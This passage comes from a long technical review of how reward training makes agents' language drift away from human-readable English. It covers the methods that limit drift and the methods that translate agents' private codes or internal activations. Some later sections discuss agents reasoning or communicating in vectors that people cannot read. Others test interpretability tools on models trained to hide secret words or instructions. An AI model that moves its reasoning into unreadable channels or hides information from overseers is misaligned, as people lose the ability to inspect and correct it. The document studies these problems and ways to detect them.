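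Their experiments are more worrying than the proof. They trained three small models on school arithmetic with DAPO and compared the traces with those of models trained to imitate worked solutions. For Llama and Gemma, other models were worse at predicting the answer from the DAPO version's traces, even when the two versions had similar accuracy. This wasn't true of Qwen, which could already solve many of the problems. But because the comparison was with imitation, it doesn't show whether a KL penalty would have kept the traces readable. Testing that would require training the same model with and without the penalty and measuring how well outside readers can follow each version's reasoning.

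## Limiting what the reward can change: frozen parts, repeated imitation and choice among human-like sentences

With a KL penalty, the reward can change any weight in the model, but drift is penalized. Developers can instead leave the reward as it is and restrict what it can change. For example, they can freeze the speaker while the listener learns, or let the reward choose only among sentences that an imitator has already written. They then don't have to decide how much drift to accept for a given gain in reward, but the restriction may stop the agents from learning something useful.

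### When to imitate and when to practise

Lowe and colleagues compared several ways of ordering imitation and self-play. In their object game, the speaker sees one of a million objects, each with six properties, and the listener must reconstruct it from a six-word message. An artificial language with one word for each of the 60 property values stands in for human language. In their picture game, the listener uses an English caption to find one photograph among ten. They scored the listener on messages in the target language, which was the artificial language in the first game and English in the second. The results therefore show how well an agent learns to understand people, and only indirectly whether people would understand the agent.

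Imitating human examples first worked better than inventing a code and correcting it afterwards, partly because agents that start without a language may never develop one. If the speaker's messages carry no information, the listener does best to ignore them, and while the listener ignores them, the speaker gains nothing by making them informative. Starting with human examples avoids this problem by giving both agents a workable language.

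Agents that develop a code have to unlearn it. Suppose a pair uses "ball" for hats and "hat" for balls, and a human example then teaches the listener that "hat" means hat. The listener still takes "ball" to mean hat, so it now has two words for hat and none for ball. In the simplified object game, a partial correction like this left the agents with a language they could no longer use to solve the task.

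Even ideal invented languages prepared an agent poorly for learning the target language. The researchers wrote 50 artificial languages that had the same structure as the target and differed only in word order and in which word stood for which value. An agent that learned from these languages before seeing examples of the target needed three times as many examples to reach 95% accuracy as an agent that had learned from 50 populations that began with imitation.

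Agents should therefore train on all the human data before self-play begins, and again later. In the picture game, agents that imitated people once and then trained only through self-play did much worse than agents that kept alternating between imitation and self-play, because self-play undid some of what they had learned from people. Repeating the imitation is easy when the human data is a set of captions. For a large language model, the developer has to keep the original training data and pay for extra training on it.

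### Freezing the speaker

The Facebook team froze one of its two negotiators in 2017. Lowe and colleagues tested a similar idea by freezing the speaker after its first round of imitation, so that self-play could change only the listener. The speaker's language then couldn't drift, but these pairs did poorly in self-play. Freezing the speaker at random, about half the time, worked better, and it slightly improved the listener's understanding of human captions compared with never freezing the speaker. The researchers add that most of the schedules performed similarly and that their ranking might change in another game.

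Freezing the speaker is easy and guarantees that its English won't change, which no penalty can do, so it is a good first experiment. If the listener can get most of the available reward by learning alone, the developer has no reason to train the speaker and risk damaging its English. In the translation game, the listener could get only about half of the reward this way.

### Why agents with the same training disagree

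Lowe and colleagues' 50 agents were trained on the same captions but started from different random weights, and they often made different predictions about the same picture.

The human captions and the reward each rule out some languages, but many languages satisfy both. Where the captions leave a message's meaning open, agents can give it different meanings. The number of possible languages shrinks with more human data and grows with a more complicated task. Sullivan and Koller report something similar in reasoning models, where separate runs of reward training with the same starting model and data produced different language habits. One model may therefore be unable to follow another's reasoning even if both trained on the same tasks.

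One remedy is to combine the agents, because they differ in their private habits but share most of what they learned from people. Lowe and colleagues took a majority vote of all 50 agents and, separately, trained a single student model to imitate them. Both methods beat an individual agent on human captions. The vote worked better than the student model but requires running 50 models for every decision.

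Combining agents can't remove a habit that most of them share. A student of agents that had each started with 1,000 captions did well with new agents of the same kind, but a student of agents that had started with 10,000 did significantly better with human captions. A population therefore makes limited human data more useful, though it requires training dozens of models, and agreement among its members isn't evidence that they agree with people.

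### Giving one listener several tasks

If all the agents in a population play the same game, they share an incentive to misread a word whenever the misreading helps. Jacob and colleagues instead had one executor follow instructors who played by different rules. They prove that this prevents drift in a very simple case, which is easiest to follow in the hat-and-ball game.

In the original game, the agents earn a point when the listener picks the object the speaker saw. Add a second game in which they earn a point when the listener picks the *other* object. Each game has its own speaker, but both speakers share a listener. Let s₁ and s₂ be the probabilities that each speaker names the object it sees, and *l* the probability that the listener reads a word the English way. Up to a constant factor, training changes them at these rates:

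- s₁: 2l − 1
- s₂: −(2l − 1)
- l: 2(s₁ − s₂)

If the two speakers start out the same, the listener doesn't change at first. A speaker with bad English teaches the listener the wrong reading in one game and the right reading in the other, and the two effects cancel out. But if *l* is above one half, s₁ rises and s₂ falls, which makes the last rate positive and moves the listener towards perfect English. The fall in s₂ also moves the second speaker towards correct English, because in the second game a speaker that sees a hat should say "ball".

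When one speaker starts at s = 0.3 and the listener at l = 0.6, joint training reverses the meanings of both words. If a second speaker that also starts at s = 0.3 is added, training ends with the English meanings instead. The proof assumes that the games are exact opposites, that the speakers start out identical and that a single number describes each agent. The result does not hold if the listener starts below one half, because the same equations then lead to the fully reversed reading.

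The evidence from the strategy game is weaker than the initial comparison suggests, because the executor trained with three instructors had also played three times as many games in total. When paired with the original instructor, it did about 12 points better than the executor trained with one. When the researchers gave the single-instructor executor three times as much practice, the gap shrank to 1.5 points, which could easily be chance.

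Jacob and colleagues also paired the executors with instructors trained separately on three unfamiliar versions of the game. When total practice was equal, the executor with three instructors led by 2.4, 4.2 and 3.5 points. Training on several tasks therefore probably helps with unfamiliar partners, but much of the original 12-point difference came from extra practice. The method suits a developer who already needs one model to do several jobs. It also depends on finding tasks in which the same misreading isn't rewarded.

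### Choosing among sentences that an imitator proposes

In all these methods, the reward can still change how at least one agent writes or reads. Lazaridou and colleagues protected the speaker's English more directly in their picture game. They trained a captioner to imitate human captions, froze it and had it draft 20 captions of the target picture each round. They used the reward to train only the speaker's separate reranker, which chose one of the 20 drafts.

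The researchers tried two rules for choosing a sentence. Both use p(s | target), the captioner's probability for a sentence *s*, which the first rule rescales over the 20 drafts.

product of experts: P(s) ∝ f(s | both pictures, target) · p(s | target)^λ

noisy channel: P(s) ∝ q(target | s, both pictures) · p(s | target)

The function *f* learns from the reward which sentences to favour for a given pair of pictures. When λ is 0, *f* alone determines the choice among the drafts. Setting λ to 1 also gives weight to the captioner's preferences. The function *q* is the speaker's estimate of the probability that a listener would pick the target, calculated by comparing the sentence with each picture separately.

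Suppose the captioner gives "Jenny is wearing a hat" a probability of 0.6 and "Mike is kicking a ball" 0.4. Jenny wears a hat in both pictures, so *q* is 0.5 for the first sentence. Mike kicks a ball only in the target, so *q* might be 0.95 for the second. Multiplying each probability by *q* gives 0.30 and 0.38, so the noisy-channel speaker sends the second, more useful sentence 56% of the time instead of 40%. The captioner can't make this adjustment because its input doesn't include the distractor.

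The table gives the results on difficult pairs of pictures. Each speaker's partner was a listener that had learned alongside it.

| Speaker | Success with partner | Success with people |
|---|---|---|
| Captioner alone | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Product of experts, λ = 0 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| Product of experts, λ = 1 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Noisy channel | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Human caption with the fewest words in common with the distractor's | 0.73 | 0.87 |

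The noisy-channel speaker was the only reranker that did significantly better with people than the captioner did. Its score was close to the 0.87 for human captions chosen to set the target apart. The product of experts did better than the noisy channel with its partner, but hardly any of that success carried over to people. This may be because *f* can attach any draft to any feature of the two pictures, whereas *q* favours a sentence only if it matches the target better than the distractor. When the researchers replaced the joint listener with a fixed one, the difference nearly disappeared, and people scored 0.87 with the noisy channel and 0.86 with the product of experts.

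Unlike a KL penalty, choosing among drafts also puts a hard limit on how much training can raise the probability of any single sentence. The speaker can send a sentence only if the captioner drafts it, and a given sentence is at most 20 times as likely to appear among 20 drafts as in one.

The same limit stops the speaker from learning to say anything the captioner rarely proposes. If one draft in ten distinguishes the target from the distractor, a set of 20 has an 88% chance of containing at least one such draft, but the chance falls to 2% if only one in a thousand does. Lazaridou and colleagues expected poor results with a general model such as GPT-2, because its sentences might have nothing to do with the situation. Current chat models can read a description of the task first, so their drafts should be much more relevant.

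Selection can't rule out private meanings, because agents can develop them even when every available sentence is a true human caption. But it is a good choice when a model already produces useful sentences but fails to pick the best one. The developer has to generate 20 messages for every message sent, but doesn't have to retrain the model that writes them. The 2017 planning negotiator worked similarly, but used simulated dialogues instead of a trained reranker.

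### Letting a student imitate a practised copy

Some tasks require wording that the imitator wouldn't produce, such as captions from a translator that has only seen talks. Lu and colleagues designed seeded iterated learning for such cases. The reward trains a temporary copy of the speaker, and the speaker that the developer keeps learns only by imitation. Each round has four steps:

1. Copy the current speaker and listener, called the students. The copies are the teachers.
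2. Train the teachers together on the task.
3. Have the teacher speaker write a message for each of many situations, always using its most probable words, and train the student speaker to imitate these messages for a short time.
4. Freeze the student speaker and train the student listener to understand it.

The improved students then start the next round. In the translation game, a round had 4,000 updates of practice, 200 of imitation and 300 for the listener.

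The idea comes from the linguist Simon Kirby's research on how languages change as each generation learns from the last. A child hears only a limited number of sentences, so patterns that apply widely survive better than arbitrary exceptions. Lu and colleagues create a similar limit by keeping imitation brief. A habit that appears in thousands of the teacher's sentences repeatedly pushes the student's weights in the same direction, so the student picks it up quickly. The student gets few chances to memorise an odd phrase that appears in a handful of sentences, so it mostly keeps its old wording there.

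Using only the teacher's most probable words also filters the language. If practice has moved the teacher from always saying "hat" to saying "hat" 60% of the time and "zib" 40%, its messages to the student still contain only "hat", but they switch entirely to "zib" once its share passes 50%. So the teacher shouldn't practise for too long. In the researchers' object game, both very short and very long practice gave worse results.

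The results of that game also complicate the explanation based on brevity. Longer imitation lowered the language score when the student learned the teacher's full probabilities, which include less common word choices, but did no harm when the student learned from the teacher's most probable words. What the student imitates may therefore matter as much as how long it imitates.

Starting each student from the previous one is also important. Lu and colleagues cite mathematical work showing that if every learner starts from scratch, the final language reflects the learners' biases rather than the initial language. When the researchers reset the student to the original model in each round, its task score soon stopped improving.

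### What it achieved in the two games

In the object game, each object had five properties with five possible values. The agents began with labelled examples of 10 objects and then practised on 30 others. At the start, they scored about 65% on the roughly 3,100 remaining objects, for both reconstructing the object and using the right words. Seeded iterated learning achieved the highest final scores on both measures. With the other methods, the agents reconstructed some objects correctly from the wrong words, which is a sign of a private code.

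In the translation game, the main competing method was joint supervised training, which adds the imitation loss on human data to the task loss at every update. The weight in the table is the multiplier on the imitation loss. The last column shows how often a separate model picked the right photograph out of 20 using the English, where guessing would score 5%.

| Training | German BLEU | English BLEU | Right photograph |
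|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.68 | 29.39 | 21.9% |
| German translator only | 22.02 | 29.39 | 21.9% |
| Both, no constraint | 27.11 | 14.50 | 9.7% |
| Joint supervised, weight 0.1 | 27.43 | 19.16 | 13.6% |
| Joint supervised, weight 1 | 27.35 | 29.73 | 23.7% |
| Joint supervised, weight 5 | 24.64 | 30.84 | 23.5% |
| Seeded iterated learning | 28.29 | 29.40 | 21.7% |

(The text of the paper gives a somewhat smaller gain in German with a frozen English translator, and a smaller loss of English without a constraint.)

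Seeded iterated learning had the best German score without losing any English. But joint supervised training with a weight of 1 was less than a point behind in German and slightly ahead in English, and more photographs could be identified from its English. Seeded iterated learning therefore has only a small advantage if the developer can find the right weight.

The filtering seems to work as intended. After most rounds of imitation, a language model assigned a higher probability to the student's English than to the teacher's. When the researchers stopped the method partway and continued with ordinary training, the English score fell sharply while the German kept improving. As with the imitation updates of 2017, the protection lasts only while the developer keeps using the method.

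Lu and colleagues also asked 22 people to compare pairs of English sentences. When people could see the French original, they preferred the sentences from seeded iterated learning to those from the untrained translator 60% of the time, though with so few comparisons this could be chance. When they saw only the English, they preferred the untrained translator's sentences to those from seeded iterated learning 59% of the time, and human captions 98% of the time. The method had prevented further damage to the English but had not made it good. For a sentence about a man cooking burgers on a black grill, it produced "a man doing the datadon a black barbecue".

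### Adding human examples to the practice

*Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020), published later that year by the same team, looked for weaknesses in both methods. When the team trained the translators for longer with joint supervised training, the English score suddenly collapsed after about 150,000 updates, and did so repeatedly. Giving the human data more weight delayed the collapse but did not prevent it, and it lowered the German score. The earlier comparison used the point in training with the best German score, so it could have missed a later failure.

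The researchers suspect that the two losses began to conflict. The human examples came from talks, while the task used photo captions. They measured the angle between the weight changes from the two losses. Early in training, the changes were roughly perpendicular, so they interfered little. Around the time of the collapse, they began to point in opposite directions. This is a correlation, and the researchers say they don't know exactly how such a conflict would cause drift.

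Seeded iterated learning didn't collapse, but its students, which never train on the human data again, came to give human translations a much lower probability than agents with joint supervised training did. They became worse at predicting what people would write, even though they could still write acceptable English.

The combined method adds the human data to the teacher's practice:

teacher's loss = task loss + α · imitation loss on human data

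student's loss = imitation loss on the teacher's messages

The teacher therefore stays closer to human language, and the student is never trained on two losses at once. This method avoided the collapse and ended with the highest English score, and its German was about as good as that of the other methods. It predicted human translations better than seeded iterated learning did, but not as well as joint supervised training. Training the student to imitate a mixture of human and teacher sentences was simpler, but it was unstable and needed careful tuning.

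Joint supervised training is the easier method to try first if the developer still has suitable human data, as long as someone monitors the English score throughout a long run. Seeded iterated learning makes more sense when that data is scarce or comes from a different subject. But it needs extra copies of the agents and a lot of training that the final speaker never receives directly. Another team also had trouble reproducing its success.

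### Pulling the weights back

That team was Noukhovitch, Lavoie and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset*. They wanted a cheaper way to undo drift and did it by editing the weights directly. During reward training, the program keeps a running average of the model's weights:

average ← η · average + (1 − η) · current weights

At regular intervals, the program replaces the current weights with the average and then resets the average to the original model's weights. The average should lie between the original and the current model, so each replacement removes some of the drift but keeps some of what the model has learned.

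The researchers tested Elastic Reset in the translation game, using larger translators than Lu and colleagues used. They trained for 50,000 updates and reset the model every 23,000 updates.

| Method | German BLEU | English BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| English translator frozen | 30.8 | 36.3 |
| Reward only | 33.2 | 29.6 |
| Seeded iterated learning | 28.2 | 27.3 |
| Joint supervised training | 32.2 | 35.2 |
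| KL penalty from a separate language model | 33.2 | 30.8 |
| Elastic Reset, with a very small KL penalty | 32.9 | 36.3 |

Elastic Reset scored 0.3 points lower on German than reward training alone, but 6.7 points higher on English. After each reset, the English score jumped. The German score dipped slightly, then recovered within about 5,000 updates.

Seeded iterated learning did worse than reward training alone in both languages, even though Noukhovitch and colleagues tuned it extensively and corresponded with its inventors. This is possibly because they trained the speaker with REINFORCE. Lu and colleagues had instead passed the listener's error back through the speaker's words, because REINFORCE gives noisier updates. Whatever the cause, the original result may depend on details of the training.

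The resets need careful timing. Noukhovitch and colleagues timed them by watching for signs of overfitting. They say that they updated the average after every training step, with η = 0.99. Half of the average would then come from the last 69 steps and practically none from the original model. An average weighted so heavily towards recent steps seems unable to undo thousands of steps of drift, so anyone copying the method should check the schedule in the published code.

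They then tried Elastic Reset on two language models. GPT-2 learned to complete film reviews with positive sentiment, and Elastic Reset did about as well as standard training with a KL penalty, with differences no larger than the variation between runs. LLaMA-7B, a model from Meta, learned to give answers to technical questions that a reward model scored highly. Elastic Reset raised its average reward by 0.96, compared with 0.81 for standard training with the same KL penalty.

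The reward-trained LLaMA models were also tested on programming, which wasn't part of the reward. The original model solved 11.0% of the problems on the first attempt. After standard training it solved 7.8%, and after training with Elastic Reset it solved 11.0%. This suggests that the resets preserved other abilities, but nobody judged whether the model's answers had become easier or harder to understand.

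Computing the average takes almost no time, and the program can store it in ordinary memory instead of on the graphics processor. Elastic Reset is therefore one of the easiest of these methods to try for a developer who already uses reward training. Since reward training has no natural stopping point, Noukhovitch and colleagues recommend comparing how much drift each method shows at the same level of reward. Otherwise, a method can appear to protect the language just because its agent has learned less.

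### Few tests in current language models

Developers of current models use several of these ideas, but there is very little published evidence on whether these methods keep a model's language readable. The large-scale example most similar to seeded iterated learning is the training of R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek had first used reward training to produce R1-Zero, which reasoned well but wrote text that was hard to read and mixed languages. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company then trained R1 by alternating between imitation and reward. R1 first imitated examples of reasoning in a conversational style, then trained for reward. DeepSeek next selected some of its outputs for another round of imitation and finished with more reward training.

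*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that the first set of examples included reasoning from R1-Zero that people had filtered and corrected. As in seeded iterated learning, a model that hadn't drifted learned from the text of a reward-trained model. But DeepSeek relied on selection and correction to remove bad habits, and its imitation phase was long. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) puts the two sets of examples at over 100,000 and about 800,000, though DeepSeek mentions only "thousands" for the first. With that much text, a student model can also learn habits that it wouldn't pick up in a short round of imitation.

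The same book reports that Alibaba followed this recipe for its larger Qwen 3 models, and Xiaomi for its MiMo model, so it is practical at scale. But DeepSeek also rewarded R1 for sticking to one language, which makes it hard to tell how much of the improvement in readability came from imitation.

In another related experiment, Liao and colleagues used self-play to train GPT-3.5 to negotiate entirely by imitating its own more successful dialogues. They also changed the scoring to make the game fully cooperative or strictly competitive. Across these versions, the trained models scored 2.5 to 6 times as high with people as the original models did. This shows that people could still work with the trained models, but the experiment didn't compare repeated imitation with another kind of reward training.

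In *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), small agents learned a simple human-designed language through supervised training while they also learned to hunt prey for a reward. When the researchers inserted a message such as "north", the agents became more likely to move that way. The agents had therefore kept the intended meanings of the direction words, which is much easier than preserving a whole human language.

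*EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) also uses a running average of the model in training, but as a replacement for the fixed original model in the KL penalty. Together with a new way of estimating the penalty, this raised a small model's score on a set of olympiad mathematics problems from 50.8% to 53.9%, and another model's score on questions that required several web-style searches from 29.7% to 45.8%. Unlike Elastic Reset, however, this change weakens the protection of readability, because the average follows the model as it drifts. The penalty therefore discourages sudden changes but sets no fixed limit on how far the language can move over a long run.

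## Letting agents keep their own code and translating it for people

Penalties, frozen parts and repeated imitation keep an agent's messages close to English, but these restrictions can reduce its reward. Developers can instead let agents use whatever code works and put a translator between them and people.

Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017), in *Translating Neuralese*, built a translator for agents that had never learned a human language. The agents had learned what to send each other by playing games together, and each message was a vector, a list of 64 numbers. The researchers called this code neuralese. In one game, two cars have to cross a foggy map without seeing each other. The messages help them avoid a crash, but a person who reads "1.0, 2.3, −0.3, 0.4" can't tell whether the numbers are a car's position or a warning to wait.

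### Messages that lead to the same belief

Translation programs usually learn from parallel text, meaning the same sentences in two languages. Nobody speaks both English and neuralese, so no such text exists. A developer could pair each vector with whatever people say most often in the same situation, but common phrases may carry little information.

Andreas and colleagues instead treat two messages as equivalent if they would give a listener the same beliefs about the speaker's situation. Suppose a car is either crossing an intersection or waiting, and the other driver considers both equally likely. The table uses invented numbers to compare an agent's vector with two things a person might say.

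| | Agent's vector | "In the intersection" | "OK" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of this message if the car is crossing | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Probability of this message if the car is waiting | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.7 |
| Listener's belief that the car is crossing | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| KL divergence from the belief the vector gives | 0 | 0.0005 | 0.37 |

People crossing say "OK" more often than "in the intersection", so a method based on frequency would choose "OK", which gives the listener no information. "In the intersection" is the better translation because it leads the listener to almost the same belief as the vector does.

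The beliefs come from Bayes' rule. If x_a is the speaker's situation, x_b is what the listener sees and z is the message, the belief is

β(z, x_b) = p(x_a | z, x_b) = p(z | x_a) · p(x_a, x_b) / Σ p(z | x′) · p(x′, x_b)

The sum runs over every situation x′ the speaker might be in. For the vector in the table, this gives 0.9 · 0.5 / (0.9 · 0.5 + 0.1 · 0.5) = 0.90.

The same message can lead to different beliefs when the listener sees different things. The translation score q therefore averages the divergence over the situations in which speakers might send either message:

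q(z, z′) = E[ KL( β(z, x_b) ‖ β(z′, x_b) ) | z, z′ ]

A score of zero means the two messages always lead to the same belief. To translate a vector, the program calculates q for every phrase on a list and picks the phrase with the lowest score. In an illustration from slides by Andreas and colleagues, "going north" scores 0.5, "crossing the intersection" 2.3, "I'm done" 0.2 and "after you" 9.7, so the translation is "I'm done".

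An exact calculation would have to cover every possible situation, so the program estimates q by sampling:

1. Draw situations for the speaker and the listener at random from the game.
2. For each pair, draw some other situations that the speaker could have been in, given what the listener sees.
3. Calculate the belief that each message gives over these possibilities, and the KL divergence between the two beliefs.
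4. Average the results, giving more weight to situations in which both messages are likely.

The third step requires a model of how each side talks, so the researchers trained one network to predict the agents' vectors from the situation and another to predict people's phrases. The method therefore needs examples of people talking about the same situations, but it doesn't need bilingual speakers.

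### A false belief that leads to the right action

The researchers chose to match the listener's beliefs rather than the listener's actions, and they explain why with a game about three shapes. One language has a name for each shape, while the other has only "few" and "many", for the number of sides. The listener must pull one lever if the shape is large and another if it is small. Suppose the shapes are a large triangle, a large hexagon and a small octagon, and the translator must translate "hexagon".

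"Many" is true, but the listener can't tell whether the shape is the hexagon or the octagon and may pull the wrong lever. "Few" makes the listener falsely believe that the shape is the triangle, but the triangle is also large, so the listener always pulls the right lever.

A developer who cares only about winning should choose "few". Andreas and colleagues chose to preserve belief because they also wanted people to understand what the agents represent. I think this choice is right for anyone who wants to inspect a system. A person who read "few" would be wrong about what the agent had sent, and wouldn't notice the mistake because the result would still be successful.

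### How much reward a translation can lose

Preserving belief also limits how much reward is lost. Andreas and colleagues prove that if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and q is at most D, a listener who relies on the translation can expect at most √(2D) less reward than one who knows the speaker's code. With D = 0.02, the loss is at most 0.2.

The proof starts from Pinsker's inequality, which limits how far apart two probability distributions can be when their KL divergence is small. With D = 0.02, replacing the original belief with the translated one changes the expected reward of any action by at most √(D/2), or 0.1. After translation, the best action can therefore look up to 0.1 worse than it is and another action up to 0.1 better, so the listener may choose an action whose expected reward is up to 0.2 below the best.

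The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The speaker sends one message and the listener takes one action.
- The reward depends only on the two players' situations and that action.
- The listener draws the correct conclusion from the message and then chooses the best action.
- The translator has the true value of q, although in practice the program estimates it.

The guarantee also covers only very close translations. Once D reaches 0.5, the permitted loss is the entire reward. In the shapes game, the divergence between "hexagon" and "many" is ln 2, or 0.69, so the limit on the loss is 1.18, which is more than the entire reward. Even using the winning phrase in the slides, which has a score of 0.2, could lose up to 0.63.

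### Colours, birds and fog

The researchers tested the translator on three games. In one, the speaker had to identify one of two colours, and the translator could use common colour words. In another, the speaker had to identify one of two bird photographs, and the translator could use the 50 most frequent two-word phrases from people's descriptions of the birds. The third was a driving game, for which the researchers recorded 382 games between pairs of crowd workers, who could send messages of one to three words.

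The table shows how often the listener identified the right colour, bird or driving situation out of two, so guessing would score 0.50. The "Frequency" method picks the phrase people use most in the same situations.

| Game | Agent to agent | Person to model of a person | Agent to model of a person: frequency | Agent to model of a person: belief | Person to agent: frequency | Person to agent: belief |
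|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Birds | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Driving | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.61 |

Matching beliefs did better than matching frequencies in every comparison. With colours, translated neuralese scored slightly higher than people's descriptions. The researchers suggest that the agents had found a better strategy than people use and that translation preserved it. The translations were lists of words such as "magenta, hot, rose" and "olive, puke, pea".

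The driving results are much weaker. After correction for guessing, the reader identified the situation from a translated message 14% of the time, compared with 54% for a message from a person. The reader was a simple program that Andreas and colleagues had fitted to human data, and it matched real people's choices 77% to 83% of the time.

In a separate test, the researchers replayed recorded human drives and translated the person's messages for an agent in the other car. Two agents that shared a code averaged 1.93 points, compared with 1.54 with belief-based translation and 1.35 with randomly chosen messages. Translation recovered about a third of the difference between random messages and a shared code. The recorded driver couldn't react to anything the agent sent, so nobody held a conversation through the translator. These experiments show only that single messages can remain useful after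 translation.

### Language models that exchange vectors

Current language models learn human language first, but researchers have found ways to let them bypass it. Before a model writes a word, its last layer produces a vector called a hidden state, which the model turns into probabilities for the next word. Writing one word discards most of the information this vector can hold. A choice among 150,000 words carries at most about 17 bits, while a vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers has room for about 65,000. *Beyond tokens* (2026) also puts the gap at a factor of 1,000 to 10,000.

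Agents can avoid this loss by sending the vectors themselves. In *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025), one agent passes its hidden states to another through a small trained adapter. Other methods send the key-value cache, the intermediate results a model stores for text it has already processed. As *Agent Primitives* (2026) explains, a model's next word depends on this cache and not directly on the text. An agent that receives another's cache can therefore continue as if it had processed the text itself, provided both use the same kind of model.

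*KVMARK* (2026) describes LatentMAS, a system that hands over the whole cache, as consistently more accurate than text-based agents in mathematics, common-sense questions and programming, with no extra training. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) trains a converter between the caches of different models. In one setting, the converter beat both text and an earlier cache-sharing method in 33 of 36 combinations of task and model pair.

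Agents may not need to send the whole cache. *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) presents a method that sends the cache from only one layer to reduce overhead. *Selective and Hybrid-State Communication for Latent Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that sending selected parts of the cache largely preserves performance.

Better results don't prove that the receiving agent has learned anything from the message. Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, tested this by replacing the sender's vectors with ones the sender had produced for a different problem. On a set of mathematics problems, the original message raised a small Qwen model's accuracy by 15 percentage points, and the replacement raised it by 8.33. So more than half of the gain didn't depend on what the sender had worked out about the problem being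 solved.

On easier arithmetic problems, the same model's accuracy fell by 1 point overall. Receiving the wrong message lowered accuracy by 6.17 points, and having the right content recovered 5.17 of them. With a larger model, both effects reversed, though that test had only 60 problems. Anyone who wants to translate such messages should run this check first, because a translator could produce a plausible sentence for a vector even if the receiver ignores the vector's content.

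According to *Dual-Cache Latent Space Communication between Heterogeneous Language Models* (2026), deployed multi-agent systems still coordinate only in natural language. *Beyond tokens* describes a consensus among researchers that agents should use text where people need to oversee them and vectors for intermediate messages. That division works only if developers know in advance which messages nobody will need to inspect, and a bad decision can easily start in an intermediate message.

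### Models that reason in vectors

A single model can skip words in the same way. In a method called Coconut, the model feeds its hidden state back in as the next input, in place of a word. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) explains that the model can do this for several steps and return to words only for its answer. Such methods typically use only about ten of these steps, according to *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026), so the reasoning is much shorter and uses less compute. *The Latent Space* (2026) adds that one vector can represent several lines of reasoning at once, while a written sentence can follow only one.

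With written reasoning, a person at least has text to judge. *Ulterior Motives* (2026) points out that the vectors used in its place have no textual interpretation of their own, which makes them efficient but also raises the safety concern. *J-CoT* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a compromise in which the model carries each intermediate thought forward as a set of weights on vocabulary words. A person could list the words with the largest weights, but those words may not mean what they would in an English sentence.

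Researchers also try to interpret the vectors directly. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) compares the vectors with written reasoning steps, then alters the vectors to see whether the answer changes as predicted. The second test matters more, because *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) argues that a visible pattern in such vectors doesn't explain what the model does with them.

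### Describing internal states in words

Andreas and colleagues' method depends on a game whose situations a program can sample. There is no comparable way to sample everything a general language model might be representing, so researchers train a second language model to describe the first one's internal states, called activations.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained "oracle" models to answer questions about such states. They inserted the vectors into the oracle's input in place of words, followed by a question in English. The oracle learned from about a million examples of answering questions about a model's instructions, classifying texts and predicting neighbouring words.

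The researchers then tested the oracle on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. Some of these models gave hints about a word but never wrote it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading internal states. For models that followed hidden instructions, it scored 59% compared with 52%. But on one of the three kinds of secret, prompting the model itself worked better.

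An oracle's question can suggest an answer. Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this by having no question. One model, the verbalizer, turns a vector into a few short passages of English. Another, the reconstructor, sees only the English and has to recover the vector. Training minimises the squared distance between the original and the reconstruction:

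loss = average ‖h − reconstruction(description of h)‖²

After training, the reconstructions accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation among the original vectors.

This setup is a reference game in which the verbalizer is the speaker, the reconstructor is a listener trained jointly with it, and the reward depends only on whether the listener recovers the vector. The translator can therefore drift in the same way as the agents it is meant to translate. In early experiments, some verbalizers began to write garbled text while reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues kept later versions readable with two familiar remedies, first training the verbalizer to imitate summaries written by Claude and then adding a KL penalty during reward training. The writing still got steadily worse.

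Andreas and colleagues' translator was tied more closely to human language than the autoencoder is, because it calculated the meaning of each English phrase from how people had used it. The autoencoder's reward does not measure how people use words.

### Checking the descriptions

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for a private code by rewording the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse. If "punk" had come to mean "child", as it did in the translation game, a paraphrase might have replaced it with "hooligan" and made reconstruction worse. The test is good evidence against a code that depends on particular words, but it can't show that the descriptions are true.

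The researchers checked whether the descriptions' claims about the text the model was processing were true. Many were false, and the share of false claims barely changed during training. Claims were more reliable when they concerned the general subject rather than details, and when they recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring words. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026), a short final phase of training that rewarded true claims and penalised false ones made the descriptions more accurate. Applying this reward throughout training made them vague and hedged.

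Researchers can't check claims about a model's plans against its input, so they test those claims by changing the model's internal state. When Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyming couplet about a carrot, the verbalizer's description suggested that the model planned to end with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description to mention a mouse, converted the original and edited descriptions back into vectors, and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's internal state. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time.

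Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that such results allow a weaker reading. A description can contain enough information to identify a vector and still be wrong about what the vector does. The edited vector also carries the content of the edit, so it may affect the model much as an added instruction would. The experiment shows that the state influences the rhyme, but it doesn't establish that "plan" is the right word for that state.

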